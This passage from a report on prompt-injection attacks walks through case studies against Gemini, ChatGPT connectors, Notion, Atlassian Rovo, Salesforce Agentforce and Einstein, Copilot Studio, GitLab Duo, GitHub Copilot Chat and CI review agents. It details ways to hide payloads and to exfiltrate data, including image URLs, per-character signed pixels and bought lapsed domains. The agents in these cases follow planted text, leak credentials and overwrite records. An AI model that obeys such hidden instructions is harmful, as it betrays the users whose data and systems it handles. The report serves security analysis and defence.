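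In January 2026, Çıtak (2026) reported in *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* that a new attack, which also began with an invitation, had got past these defences. This time the instructions were in the event's description, written in natural language and, according to Android Authority, in plain sight. When the user asked a question such as whether she was free on Saturday, Gemini summarised her private meetings and wrote the summary into a new calendar event that the attacker could read. Google has since added further protections, according to Çıtak.

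### False summaries, stolen data and unwanted actions

The false warning in Gmail can harm only recipients who believe it and call the telephone number it gives, so 0din rated the risk as moderate. Nassi and colleagues rated phishing through Gemini as a very high risk, arguing that people trust Google's assistant more than they trust a text message or an email, but they did not measure this trust. The two ratings use different scales, so they don't contradict each other, but read separately they give very different impressions of the danger.

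Data is stolen before the victim sees any output to judge. In the Superhuman case, the emails leaked while the browser was displaying the answer, and no later fix could have retrieved them. The software's maker can try to block every route by which data can leave, but there are many. In these cases, data left through an image, a web search and, in Miggo's attack, the calendar itself.

Hidden text can make an assistant take unwanted actions without deceiving the user or sending data out, and the damage depends on which tools the assistant has. Nassi and colleagues rated deleting a meeting as minor because the user can reschedule it, and opening a window as severe because a burglar can climb through it. But even a deleted meeting is easy to restore only if somebody notices that it is missing. Asking the user for confirmation protects better against unwanted actions than against false summaries,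 because she can refuse to open the window, but the assistant has to ask before it acts. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, Salt Labs found in 2026 that content in an email could make the AI agent Manus run code before its warning appeared, a flaw that is no longer present.

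## Case reports: shared documents and knowledge bases

A document can stay in use for years, whereas a planted email lands in one mailbox and newer messages push it out of sight within days. For example, a purchasing clerk might save a supplier's 40-page guide to the company's shared drive. Six months later, a colleague in another department asks the company's assistant about delivery times. The assistant searches the drive, finds a relevant passage in the guide and passes it to the model. The colleague has never opened the guide and may not know the company has it.

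To speed up such searches, the software usually splits files into passages in advance and stores them in a searchable index. An attacker who hides instructions in the guide can't choose who will ask a question, when, or about what. If the search returns a different passage, the model never receives the payload. But the assistant typically works with the access rights of the person who asks. If the finance director asks about delivery times, a payload in a file that a clerk saved can direct the assistant to anything the finance director is allowed to read.

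A user can also upload a file to a chat. The model then normally receives the text directly, so the attacker doesn't depend on a search to retrieve it. The attacker still needs someone to upload the file, but many people use assistants to avoid reading long documents themselves. Most of the demonstrations below began with an upload.

### A Google Doc and ChatGPT's connectors

Connectors let ChatGPT search a user's accounts on other services, such as Google Drive, SharePoint and GitHub. In August 2025, the security company Zenity showed at the Black Hat conference how an attacker could use this feature to steal data from those accounts.

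Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack in which a user uploads a document and asks ChatGPT to summarise it. The document contains instructions in tiny white type, and ChatGPT follows them instead of writing the summary. It searches the user's Google Drive for API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to other services, and puts them into the web address of an image in its answer. The keys leak when the user's browser loads the image, as the emails did in the Superhuman case.

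The researchers' first attempt failed because ChatGPT checked each image's address before displaying it and rejected their server. OpenAI had added the check because it knew that images could leak data. The researchers then moved the image to a large commercial storage service that the check accepted. Customers of that service can log every request for their files, including any data attached to the address, and the researchers found the stolen keys in the log. Allowing a familiar host offers little protection if anyone can open an account there, and Superhuman's list of allowed sites had the same weakness.

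The researchers wrote the payload as if the document had ended and the user were speaking again. It told a story about a developer who urgently needed the keys to meet a deadline. Zenity Labs says the story was meant to overcome ChatGPT's reluctance to handle sensitive data. The imitation of a user fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge the source of a text mostly by its wording. But Zenity reported no success rate and no test without the story, so it isn't clear how much the story or the imitation contributed.

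Accounts of the attack differ on what the victim has to do. In Zenity's walkthrough, she uploads the document. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that sharing the document with her was enough. It would then appear in her Drive, where ChatGPT could find it while answering an unrelated request, such as one for a summary of her last meeting with a colleague. This version would be considerably worse, because anyone who knows a person's email address can share a Google Doc with them. But it works only if ChatGPT's search returns the planted document for that request, and neither account gives a figure for how often it would.

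Zenity also considers a malicious employee, who could add a payload to every document he can edit, or send colleagues long, trustworthy-looking files, hoping they will ask ChatGPT to summarise them.

OpenAI quickly fixed the flaw that Zenity demonstrated. According to The Decoder, the attack could extract only small amounts of data, not whole documents. Even a small amount could include an API key, which is short and may give access to an entire service.

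Zenity argues that software companies rely too heavily on what it calls soft boundaries, such as extra training and statistical filters, which only make a model less likely to follow planted text. It prefers hard boundaries, which make an action technically impossible. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* gives ChatGPT's check of web addresses as an example of a hard boundary, but Zenity got past that check. A hard boundary blocks only what its designers thought to exclude, and this one allowed a popular storage service. Zenity also says that vendors often loosen hard boundaries under competitive pressure because they make products less useful.

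### Two ways out of Notion

Notion 3.0, released in September 2025, added agents that can work across a team's pages. The day after the release, Willison relayed a report of an attack in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*. Abi Raghuram of the security company CodeIntegrity had hidden white text in a PDF and asked Notion's agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, to process the file.

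The agent followed the hidden text. It opened a list of clients, extracted their names, companies and the annual revenue from each, and joined these details into one long web address. It then gave the address to its web search tool. The hidden text had described the address as part of an internal company system, but it belonged to the attacker, who could read the client details from the request.

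People often overlook that a search request sends information out as well as bringing it in. Notion's search tool accepted complete web addresses as well as search words, and Willison suggested removing the web address option as a short-term fix. He also warned that connecting Notion to GitHub, Gmail or Jira might give an attacker another way to get data out. Notion let users decide whether to connect these services, and he thought users were unlikely to understand the danger.

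PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, published in January 2026, describes a different way to get data out. PromptArmor hid the payload in a job applicant's CV, in white one-point type between the applicant's title and contact details, and covered it with a white image. A recruiter uploaded the CV and asked Notion AI to update the notes on the candidate in a hiring tracker, a page listing the applicants for a job.

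The hidden instructions made Notion AI collect all the text in the tracker, write it into the address of an image and insert the image into the page. Notion then displayed a prompt to confirm that the recruiter trusted the external site. By then, Notion had saved the edit and the recruiter's browser had requested the image, so the attacker received the data whether she accepted or refused. The data included salary expectations, feedback on candidates, internal details of the job and the company's diversity hiring goals.

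As in the Manus case, the warning came too late to prevent the theft. A late confirmation prompt may be worse than none, because a user who clicks "no" has good reason to think she stopped the theft and will not report it.

Notion also had a defence at an earlier stage, a language model that scanned uploaded files and warned users about malicious ones. PromptArmor argues that a payload could persuade this model, too, that the file was safe, but it didn't concentrate on getting past the scanner because it was investigating how data could leave Notion. The demonstration therefore doesn't establish how easily a stranger's CV would have reached Notion AI without a warning. PromptArmor adds that Notion didn't appear to scan web pages, Notion pages or connected sources such as Notion Mail, so an attacker could have avoided the scanner by using one of those.

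PromptArmor submitted its report on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a company that receives and sorts bug reports for other companies. The report was closed five days later as "Not Applicable", and PromptArmor records no further explanation. PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January 2026. Notion contacted PromptArmor the same day and explained that HackerOne's staff had assessed the report before it reached Notion's own team. Notion had a fix in place by that night.

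The label "Not Applicable" is poor evidence of what Notion thought about the flaw, since its engineers apparently hadn't considered it. The case also shows that how soon a reported flaw is fixed can depend on who reads the report first. Two weeks of private correspondence led to no fix, but Notion fixed the flaw within a day of its publication.

The fix Notion confirmed was for document edits. PromptArmor had also found that the assistant in Notion Mail could load an attacker's image in a draft. If a user asked for a draft based on one trustworthy page and one planted page, the image could leak text from the trustworthy one. This flaw was narrower, because the assistant seemed to read only the pages the user named. PromptArmor's timeline doesn't mention a fix for it.

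### Atlassian Rovo

Rovo is Atlassian's assistant for Confluence and for Jira, a program teams use to track tasks and faults as tickets. It can also search connected services such as Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Atlassian turns it on by default in its Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* begins with a user who uploads a file called "Backlog Guide", which contains a hidden payload, and asks Rovo to organise her Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as it would for any such request, then attaches what it finds to the attacker's web address and opens that address. The attacker can read the tickets and documents in his server's log. If the user comes back to the chat later, she sees sensible suggestions for her tickets and no sign of the theft.

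The attack worked because Rovo could open a web address it had written itself. An address that an assistant writes after reading company data can contain that data, whereas opening a link from search results reveals very little because the address existed before the assistant read the data. The attacks on ChatGPT and Notion also depended on newly written addresses, but sent them through images and a search tool. Software could check where an address came from and refuse any that the model had written, but PromptArmor found no such check in Rovo.

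PromptArmor says the attack still worked when administrators switched off Rovo's web search for the whole organisation, because the setting removed the search but not the separate tool that opens pages. Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo* warns that a connected tool may keep working when web access is off. The Hacker News (2026) points out that Atlassian's page on the setting doesn't make clear whether it covers addresses that Rovo composes. It also notes that only PromptArmor has reported this bypass, so the finding still needs an independent test.

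A few weeks before PromptArmor contacted Atlassian, a customer asked whether hidden instructions in a file could trick Rovo. Colon's (2026) *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?* answered no, arguing that Rovo treats file content as data and that users' content cannot override its system instructions. That answer was wrong if PromptArmor's account is accurate. Colon is a "Community Champion" on Atlassian's forum, and the post is not an official statement.

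Colon also wrote that Rovo can't bypass the permissions set in Atlassian's products. PromptArmor's findings don't contradict this, since Rovo took only data that the user herself could open. The permission system checks whether she may read a page, not whether Rovo should then send it to a stranger. Permissions do limit the damage, because a payload that reaches a junior employee can't collect the whole company's files. But companies buy an assistant like Rovo to search everything an employee has access to, which is often a great deal.

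PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, but The Hacker News objects that the victim has to give Rovo the planted file and then make a request. The EchoLeak attack required less from the victim, because the email arrived in her mailbox without her doing anything.

Another flaw in Rovo became public at about the same time, and it is easy to confuse the two. Varonis, a data security company, found that an attacker could put instructions into a link to Rovo's chat page, and Rovo would carry them out if a logged-in user clicked the link. The attack, which Varonis called RovoBlast, didn't need a document or any hidden text. The dates for this flaw come from *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)* (2026), the record kept by Bugcrowd, which handled the report.

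| | Hidden text in a file | RovoBlast link |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Atlassian | 23 May 2026 | 4 November 2025 |
| Atlassian's response | Thanks and a case number on 25 May; no reply to messages of 4 June and 29 July | $6,000 reward on 6 January 2026 |
| Publication | 5 August 2026 | July 2026 |
| Fix | None confirmed by 8 August 2026 | 8 July 2026 |

Atlassian took six months to fix RovoBlast after accepting and paying for the report. Ten weeks without a substantive reply about the file attack therefore don't prove that Atlassian had dismissed it. The July fix may have affected both flaws, though neither disclosure addresses this. PromptArmor wrote on 5 August that Rovo was still vulnerable.

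Atlassian has since made a statement that seems to apply to the file attack, although the company gave it to a journalist writing about RovoBlast. In SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian's Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*, a spokesperson says that an attack requires a user to give Rovo untrusted content containing a prompt injection, which describes an uploaded file much better than a link. The spokesperson calls this an industry-wide problem, compares it to phishing and advises customers to verify that content comes from a trusted source. Atlassian also says it is working with customers on protective controls and investing in further solutions. It doesn't announce a fix for the file attack, and it appears not to have announced one since.

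Hidden-text injection is only partly comparable to phishing. Training can teach employees to refuse the request in a phishing email, but they never see a hidden payload, whose instructions are meant for Rovo. Checking who sent a file won't help if an honest colleague downloaded it from the web and passed it on. According to PromptArmor, the payload could also arrive in a support ticket or through a connected service, in which case no employee would have chosen to upload it.

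Customers' only remaining option is to limit what Rovo can reach. The Hacker News explains that administrators can block it for individual apps and, on some Enterprise plans, for groups of users. If a company has several Jira apps on one site, Rovo's search and chat stay available as long as any of those apps has Rovo switched on. Neither PromptArmor nor Varonis reports that anyone has used these attacks against a real organisation.

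### Text that nobody uploads

In their reports on Notion and Rovo, PromptArmor's researchers say that a payload would work just as well from a Notion page, a ticket or a connected service, but they demonstrated the attack only with uploaded files. The claim is plausible because all of this text ends up in the same sequence of tokens. However, uploaded files and retrieved pages reach the model somewhat differently. A company may scan one and not the other, as Notion apparently did, and a search may return only a few passages that don't include the payload.

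EchoLeak is better evidence that retrieval can deliver a payload, since Copilot found the planted email through its own search. PromptArmor had also studied such assistants before Notion and Rovo. Bored Reading, a site that collects blog posts, lists PromptArmor's 2024 report on data theft from Slack AI through indirect prompt injection. Slack AI answers employees' questions from the company's existing chat messages. Kai Greshake, whose team had named indirect prompt injection, co-wrote an even earlier report on the writing assistant Writer.com.

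Retrieval also makes an attack harder to investigate. A user who uploads a file knows which file she gave the assistant, but if the assistant has searched thousands of pages, she may not know which one contained the payload. Unless the software logs every passage it retrieves, the company's security staff may not be able to find out either. Until they find it, the document stays in the index and can affect the next person who asks a similar question.

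### Collapsed blocks in a knowledge base

A knowledge base is a company's collection of reference pages, often kept in a program like Notion or Confluence. The risk from collapsed blocks, such as Notion's toggles and Confluence's expand macros, is an inference from how software extracts text. Neither CodeIntegrity nor PromptArmor hid its payload in such a block.

The inference is that an editor can put a sentence inside a block that appears closed to readers, which takes a few seconds, and that the software then passes the sentence to the model. Notion's and Atlassian's documentation supports the second step for programs that request a page as Markdown or stored markup. It is weaker evidence about Notion AI and Rovo, because a company's own assistant may load pages differently.

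Finally, the model has to follow the instruction. The attacks above show that models can follow hidden text from a PDF or an uploaded document. A folded instruction might work differently, because it can arrive between tags that mark it as part of a collapsible section. A model might treat such text as less important, or it might ignore the tags, as the models in Ye and colleagues' experiments gave little weight to labels.

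A company could test this safely on its own pages. A tester would put a harmless instruction, such as a request to end every summary with a certain word, inside a closed toggle on one page and in open text on an otherwise identical page, then ask the assistant to summarise each page 50 times. If the word appeared about equally often for both pages, folding would hide an instruction from readers without weakening its effect on the model. If the word never appeared for the folded version, the tester would need to ask the assistant about a fact found only in the toggle, to check whether the model had received the text at all.

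An attacker who hides a payload in a collapsed block instead of white type risks exposing it to any reader who opens the block. But a closed section looks normal on a wiki page, and a security program that searches for white or tiny text would miss it. A program that compares the visible page with the extracted text would flag it, but would also flag every other closed section in the knowledge base.

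The attacker would also need permission to edit the page, or a way to get the text onto it through someone who does. For an insider of the kind Zenity describes, this is easy but risky, since wikis usually record who made each change. An outsider could send a long document and hope that an employee pastes it into a closed section for reference. The page's history would then attribute the payload to the employee.

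## Case reports: customer records and support tickets

Customer relationship management (CRM) software automatically stores text from strangers. Companies publish forms and email addresses to attract enquiries from people they don't know, and the software files whatever arrives. To plant text in a company wiki, an outsider usually needs an employee to put it there.

### From a web form to a customer record

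Salesforce, one of the largest makers of CRM software, has an enquiry form called Web-to-Lead. A website visitor or conference attendee enters their name, company, email address and a description of what they want, and the software creates a lead, the record of a possible customer.

Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* explains that Salesforce's Email-to-Case feature turns each email to a support address into a case, Salesforce's word for a support ticket, and that Web-to-Case does the same with each form submission. Companies often put these forms on public pages that don't require a login. Notes from a sales call can also end up in a customer's record, as can a support chat if the software saves it.

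Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, looked for the best place on a Web-to-Lead form to plant instructions. Its report, which Nytro (2025) reposted in *ForcedLeak* on a security forum, lists the fields' length limits. The first name and company fields each hold 40 characters, and the last name and email fields each hold 80. The description field holds 42,000 characters, or about 7,000 words, roughly half an hour's reading. A salesperson with 50 new leads won't read that much about any of them, so an attacker could leave instructions there in ordinary type and expect nobody to see them.

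Noma's payload was only a few lines long, and anyone who opened the record could have read it in seconds. It would have gone unnoticed only if the employee left the reading to the agent, but companies buy such agents in large part to do that reading.

### ForcedLeak

Noma called its attack ForcedLeak. It affected companies that used Web-to-Lead with Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the severity score rose from 9.1 to 9.4 out of 10.

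The researchers began by asking Agentforce what colour red and yellow make. It answered "orange", and they concluded that the agent had few limits on what it would discuss. That answer is weak evidence of a security flaw, since an agent could answer questions about colours and still refuse to leak data.

They then submitted a lead under an invented name. The description looked like a list of questions from a prospective customer, some of them harmless. One item was a request for the email addresses of the company's other leads, and the last was an instruction for the agent to end its reply with an image whose web address contained those email addresses.

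The lead had no effect until an employee asked about it. In the demonstration, the employee asked the agent to check the lead, answer the person's questions and draft an email to them with the results. An employee might well ask for that, but the wording helped the attacker because it directed the agent to answer any questions in the lead. Noma calls this request the "final optimized prompt". It reports no success rate and no test with a more neutral request, such as asking for a summary of the lead, so the attack may be less reliable in ordinary use.

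The agent searched the CRM for the leads' email addresses and put them into the image's URL. Salesforce's page, like Superhuman's, restricted the domains from which the browser could load images. One of the permitted domains had once served Salesforce, but its registration had lapsed, and Noma bought it for $5. When the browser requested the image, it sent the email addresses to Noma's server.

Noma says the theft required a way past this restriction, and the lapsed domain may not have been the only one. The list of permitted sites in Noma's report also covers every address under Amazon's cloud domain, where any customer can host files, and Zenity had taken data out of ChatGPT through a commercial storage service. Noma doesn't report trying an Amazon address, but if one would have worked, recovering the lapsed domain would not have been enough to prevent the theft.

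### The list of trusted addresses

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September. In between, Salesforce regained control of the domain. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, since 8 September an administrator has also had to approve any external web address before an agent can write or open it. Salesforce's own addresses are allowed by default.

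PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* describes how this works in Agentforce's chat window. Before the agent's answer appears, the software replaces every address that isn't on the list with a placeholder, so the browser can't load images from those addresses and the user can't click links to them. It also replaces addresses inside HTML and style rules, so an attacker can't easily draw a fake login screen over the chat.

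This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce calls it a control for use "after a successful prompt injection", allowing that planted text may sometimes work.

Administrators decide how strict the list is, and they can approve a whole domain with a wildcard. PromptArmor warns against doing this for sites that host material from the public. In *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, its instructions for a newer product, Salesforce uses Google's document site as the example of an address to trust. The Superhuman attack exploited an exception for the same site. Companies have a good reason to add it, since the agent needs it to read their files in Google Drive. PromptArmor advises blocking images from trusted sites unless the agent needs to display them.

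The list also doesn't stop attacks that don't need a web address. An agent can send data in an email or change a record without writing a link, and researchers have demonstrated both.

### Corrupted records in Einstein

Einstein is Salesforce's AI assistant for its CRM. In an attack that Zenity presented in August 2025, planted support tickets made Einstein overwrite customers' contact details, and no data left the company.

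Salesforce had designed Einstein to resist this kind of attack. Most agents pass the result of a tool call, such as a database search, to the model, which decides what to do next. Einstein instead showed the result directly to the user, without the model processing it first. However, Zenity found that the result stayed in the conversation, so the model received it with the user's next question.

To test this, the researchers created a ticket and used its subject line to tell Einstein that the user's name was Tom. They asked Einstein for the open tickets and then for the user's name, and it answered "Tom". The subject line printed in Zenity's post also contains invisible tag characters that spell out a remark that the question is work-related. Zenity doesn't mention these characters, so it's unclear whether they affected the answer, but they are an example of truly hidden text in a payload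 written for a customer record.

In a second test, a planted ticket made Einstein give a false list of customer accounts. The ticket didn't appear on the screen because Einstein displayed only the first three results, though the model received more. Google Calendar similarly hid planted event titles from Gemini users behind "Show more".

The search results included only one free-text field, the subject line, which holds 255 characters. That was too short for the full attack, so Zenity spread the instructions over four tickets, presenting them as a new company policy. When an employee asked Einstein for the open tickets and then asked what the first one was about, Einstein replaced the contact details of every customer in the test system with an email address the researchers had chosen.

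The attack worked only if the employee asked both questions and the company had let Einstein update contacts, which it can't do by default. Zenity points out that enabling this takes two clicks, but has no figures on how many companies have done so.

A company with a backup can restore its customers' contact details once somebody notices that they are wrong. Until then, its messages to those customers go to the wrong address, which may belong to the attacker.

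Salesforce told Zenity that its engineers already knew about the problem and that it doesn't give dates for fixes. The attack still worked when Zenity wrote its post. According to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, on 14 August 2025 the company changed the action Zenity had misused so that a person must confirm each update. On 25 August it extended this requirement to eight more actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password. The advisories cite the risk of prompt injection but don't mention Zenity.

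This confirmation comes before the action, unlike the warning in Notion. It applies to Salesforce's standard actions. For actions that companies build themselves, Salesforce only recommends it.

### Customer data sent by email

*A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how Zenity made a simplified copy of a customer-service agent and attacked the copy. The consulting firm McKinsey had built the original with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and Microsoft had showcased it on its YouTube channel. The agent watched a mailbox, looked up each customer who wrote in and forwarded the message to the right employee. Zenity connected its copy to Salesforce, whereas McKinsey's agent used several other databases.

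In an earlier test, the copy had revealed the names of its data files and tools to an outsider. Zenity then emailed it, claiming to correct a mistake in its instructions, and the copy replied with the contents of a file listing account managers. A second email made it search Salesforce and send back dozens of customer records, as many as would fit in one message.

This attack was fully zero-click because the agent began work as soon as an email arrived, without an employee asking it anything. The instructions were visible, but nobody looked at the email before the agent acted on it.

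Sharbat claims in the heading that a company's entire CRM was stolen, but the demonstration involved only dozens of test records. The experiment shows that Copilot Studio allowed a developer to build an agent with this weakness. Zenity never attacked McKinsey's own agent, so there is no evidence from the experiment that it leaked anything. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), written for Microsoft administrators, expresses a general distrust of overhyped security research but calls Zenity's report sobering.

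Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft fixed it on 24 April, rated it critical and paid Zenity $8,000. The original attack emails stopped working, apparently because a classifier now recognised them. Sharbat expects differently worded emails to still get through, and advises companies to specify which senders can trigger an agent. That is practical for an internal mailbox, but a customer-service agent has to accept email from strangers.

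A year later, the security company Capsule published two similar attacks, this time through forms. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes both. In ShareLeak, an attacker put instructions in the comments field of a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing files and lists. An agent built with Copilot Studio processed the form, collected customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected lists, and emailed them out.

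PipeLeak began like ForcedLeak, with a lead planted in Agentforce that an employee later asked the agent to review. The agent retrieved many leads at once and emailed them to the attacker. Capsule published the attack seven months after Salesforce began enforcing its list of trusted web addresses, but sending an email doesn't require a web address.

Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the method of extracting the data "configuration-specific", because companies could already require a person to approve an agent's actions. Capsule objected that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. An employee who checked the outgoing email would probably notice a long list of other people's contact details. But companies that receive thousands of enquiries want an agent so that nobody has to check every reply, and if approval is optional, many will probably leave it off.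 Salesforce seems to have partly accepted this. According to Claw Times, a minor site relaying a VentureBeat report, Salesforce has fixed the specific attack and now requires confirmation by default when an agent acts by email.

It is less clear how well Microsoft's fix for ShareLeak worked. According to Claw Times, Capsule reported the flaw on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026, but the patch didn't fully prevent data theft. CSO Online reports that data got out even when Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged suspicious behaviour, but doesn't say whether this happened before or after the patch. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) treats both flaws as patched.

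### Real victims

None of these researchers reported an attack on a real company. For ShareLeak, STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) relays Microsoft's official status as "Not Exploited".

In its statements on ForcedLeak, Salesforce didn't say whether anyone had abused the flaw. It told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that it knew of the flaw and had released patches. In SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, it called prompt injection a complex and evolving area. Salesforce does sometimes volunteer whether a flaw has been exploited. In June 2025, it announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited an unrelated flaw. Its silence about ForcedLeak could mean that it found evidence of abuse, didn't look for any or wasn't asked.

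Criminals stole data from Salesforce customers in 2025, and TechNadu mentions an FBI alert that September about two groups responsible. TechNadu doesn't connect them with ForcedLeak, and the thefts aren't evidence that anyone used planted leads.

Companies can look for attempts themselves, because a planted lead stays in the CRM until someone deletes it. Noma recommends searching existing leads for unusual instructions or formatting. A company would also need records of the agent's searches and outgoing requests to learn whether an attempt succeeded.

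## Case reports: code review and issue trackers

Programmers who work together keep their code in a shared project called a repository, usually on a hosting site such as GitHub or GitLab. To change the code, a programmer normally sends a pull request, which Malwarebytes (2026) explains as a formal "please review and add my changes" request. GitLab calls it a merge request. It has a title, a description written by the programmer and a list of the lines to add or remove. Colleagues write review comments underneath, and someone in charge of the project accepts or rejects the change.

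An issue is an entry in the project's list of bugs and feature requests. For example, someone reports that a button doesn't work, others discuss the problem below the report, and a maintainer closes the issue once someone has fixed it.

On most public projects, anyone with a free account can open an issue or send a pull request. Only invited people can access private projects, but many programmers use the same account for both kinds. An assistant with that account's permissions can read a stranger's pull request and private code from the programmer's employer in the same conversation.

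### Comments that don't appear on the page

People write pull requests, issues and review comments in Markdown. The site stores what the writer typed and converts it to HTML when someone opens the page. HTML comments remain in the stored text but don't appear on the page. Projects often use them in the template for a new issue to remind the writer, while typing, to list the steps that led to the fault.

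When a stranger sends a pull request with a hidden comment, the maintainer gets the usual notification, but it doesn't show the comment, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*.

Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) compares several places to hide instructions in a GitHub issue. The target was GitHub's Copilot, which can write the fix for an issue that a maintainer assigns to it. A maintainer is unlikely to assign an issue that obviously contains instructions for an AI system, so the researchers needed text that Copilot would receive but the maintainer would not see. HTML comments failed because GitHub's software removed them before passing the issue to Copilot. A description attached to an empty image left a suspicious gap on the page. The researchers finally put the text inside an HTML element meant for pictures,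 and Copilot produced a pull request containing a backdoor.

Pull requests and issues can also contain folded sections, made with the HTML details element, which programmers use for long error logs. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates to outside packages, puts each package's release notes in a folded section of its pull request, so the folded text may come from someone who has never dealt with the project. None of the attacks described here used a folded section. An HTML comment hides text better because a reader can't click it open, so an attacker would have reason to prefer a folded section mainly where the software strips comments.

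Reviewers also tend to skip images. In Ghostcommit, a proof of concept that Malwarebytes reported in July 2026, the ASSET Research Group put instructions inside an image and mentioned the image in a file of standing guidance for coding agents. An agent that worked on the project later followed the instructions in the image.

### GitLab Duo

GitLab Duo is GitLab's built-in assistant and runs on Anthropic's Claude. To explain a merge request, it reads the whole page, including the description, comments and code. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published on 22 May 2025, describes tests in which the company planted instructions in merge requests, issues, source code and commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to each saved change). Duo followed instructions in all of these places.

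The researchers hid text by encoding it and by using invisible Unicode characters. They also wrote in white text using GitLab's support for mathematical formulas, which lets a writer choose the text colour.

Duo can read whatever the user can read, and it can look up merge requests she doesn't have open. In the main demonstration, the payload was in a code file in a merge request on a public project. When the victim asked Duo an ordinary question about the file, Duo fetched the code changes from a private project she was working on and leaked them through an image's web address, as in the Superhuman case.

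GitLab filtered Duo's answers for dangerous HTML, but the filter let images through. The page also displayed each answer line by line as it arrived, so the browser could act on an image tag before the software had determined whether the tag was only part of a code sample. Willison, in a post under the same title, called the attack another example of a classic method, stealing data through Markdown images.

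Legit reported the flaw on 12 February 2025. GitLab then stopped Duo from displaying images and forms that point to sites outside gitlab.com. GitLab told Legit it had also fixed the prompt injection, but Legit describes only the display change. That change doesn't prevent attacks that work without sending data out. In Legit's tests, hidden text also made Duo recommend a malicious package, present a dangerous link as safe and vouch for a malicious merge request. A reviewer who relies on Duo might then accept the code.

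### CamoLeak

In June 2025, Omer Mayraz, who had also found the GitLab flaw, discovered a similar one in GitHub's Copilot Chat. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* rates its severity 9.6 out of 10. Mayraz put instructions in an HTML comment in a pull request's description. When a different user asked Copilot to explain the pull request, Copilot followed the instructions with that user's permissions, which included access to her private repositories.

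GitHub already had a restriction much like the one GitLab had just added. Its pages load images only from GitHub's own addresses. If a programmer includes an image from another site, GitHub replaces the address with one on its relay server, Camo, and adds a cryptographic signature. Camo fetches the image only if the signature is valid. An assistant can't produce a valid signature for a new address it writes with stolen data in it.

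Mayraz got around this by having GitHub sign a separate image address for each letter and symbol in advance. The hidden comment listed these addresses and asked Copilot to spell out private text with the images, as a kind of game. The images were single transparent pixels, so the victim saw nothing. Her browser requested them one after another, and Mayraz could read the text from the order in which the requests reached his server.

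Mayraz used this method to extract the description of an undisclosed security flaw from an issue in a private project. He also had Copilot search the victim's code for keys to Amazon's cloud service and leak the result. Because the method sends one image per character, it is better suited to stealing a short key than a whole program.

GitHub reported that the flaw was fixed as of 14 August 2025. It had stopped Copilot Chat from displaying any images, a blunter measure than GitLab's and one that doesn't depend on a list of trusted sites. But in an earlier version of the attack, Copilot had put private data into an ordinary link for the victim to click. Legit doesn't mention any change to links or to how Copilot treats hidden comments, and it gives no success rate for this attack or the one on Duo.

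OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists press coverage of CamoLeak from 8 October 2025. It classifies CamoLeak as an incident, partly because the flaw leaked private code. But Legit demonstrated the theft on its own private repository and reports no victims, so counting such entries as real attacks overstates the total.

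Nearly a year after GitHub's fix, prompt injection through hidden comments still worked on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing code. eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* describes an attack on programmers who connect a coding assistant to the service. Azure DevOps doesn't show HTML comments in a pull request's description, but the connection passes them to the assistant. An attacker with access to one project could therefore give instructions to an assistant that can act in every project its user can open.

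### Reviewers that run without a person

Duo and Copilot Chat act only after someone asks a question. Many projects also run agents in their build pipeline, a series of jobs that can start automatically when someone sends a pull request or opens an issue. The hosting service starts a temporary machine, called a runner, which compiles and tests the code and, for a release, publishes the finished program. GitHub's system for this is GitHub Actions. The runner often holds credentials because a job needs them to publish a program where users can download it.

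Microsoft (2026) describes review agents that start when a pull request arrives, read its title, description, comments and changed lines, and post their findings. Some can also edit files and open pull requests. *GitInject* (2026), a paper on attacks against such agents, reports that they hold a token for the repository and can run commands on the runner, which completes the lethal trifecta.

In April 2026, Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University published an attack called Comment and Control on three of these agents. SecurityWeek reports that a pull request title made Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review run commands, collect credentials and publish them as a security finding or an entry in the job's log. Google's Gemini CLI Action exposed a complete API key after reading a planted title and comments on an issue.

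The agents returned the credentials through GitHub itself, in a comment or a commit, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. Anyone can read those on a public project, so the researchers didn't need a server of their own to collect the credentials. Blocking outside images, as GitLab and GitHub had done for their chat assistants, would not have stopped the leak.

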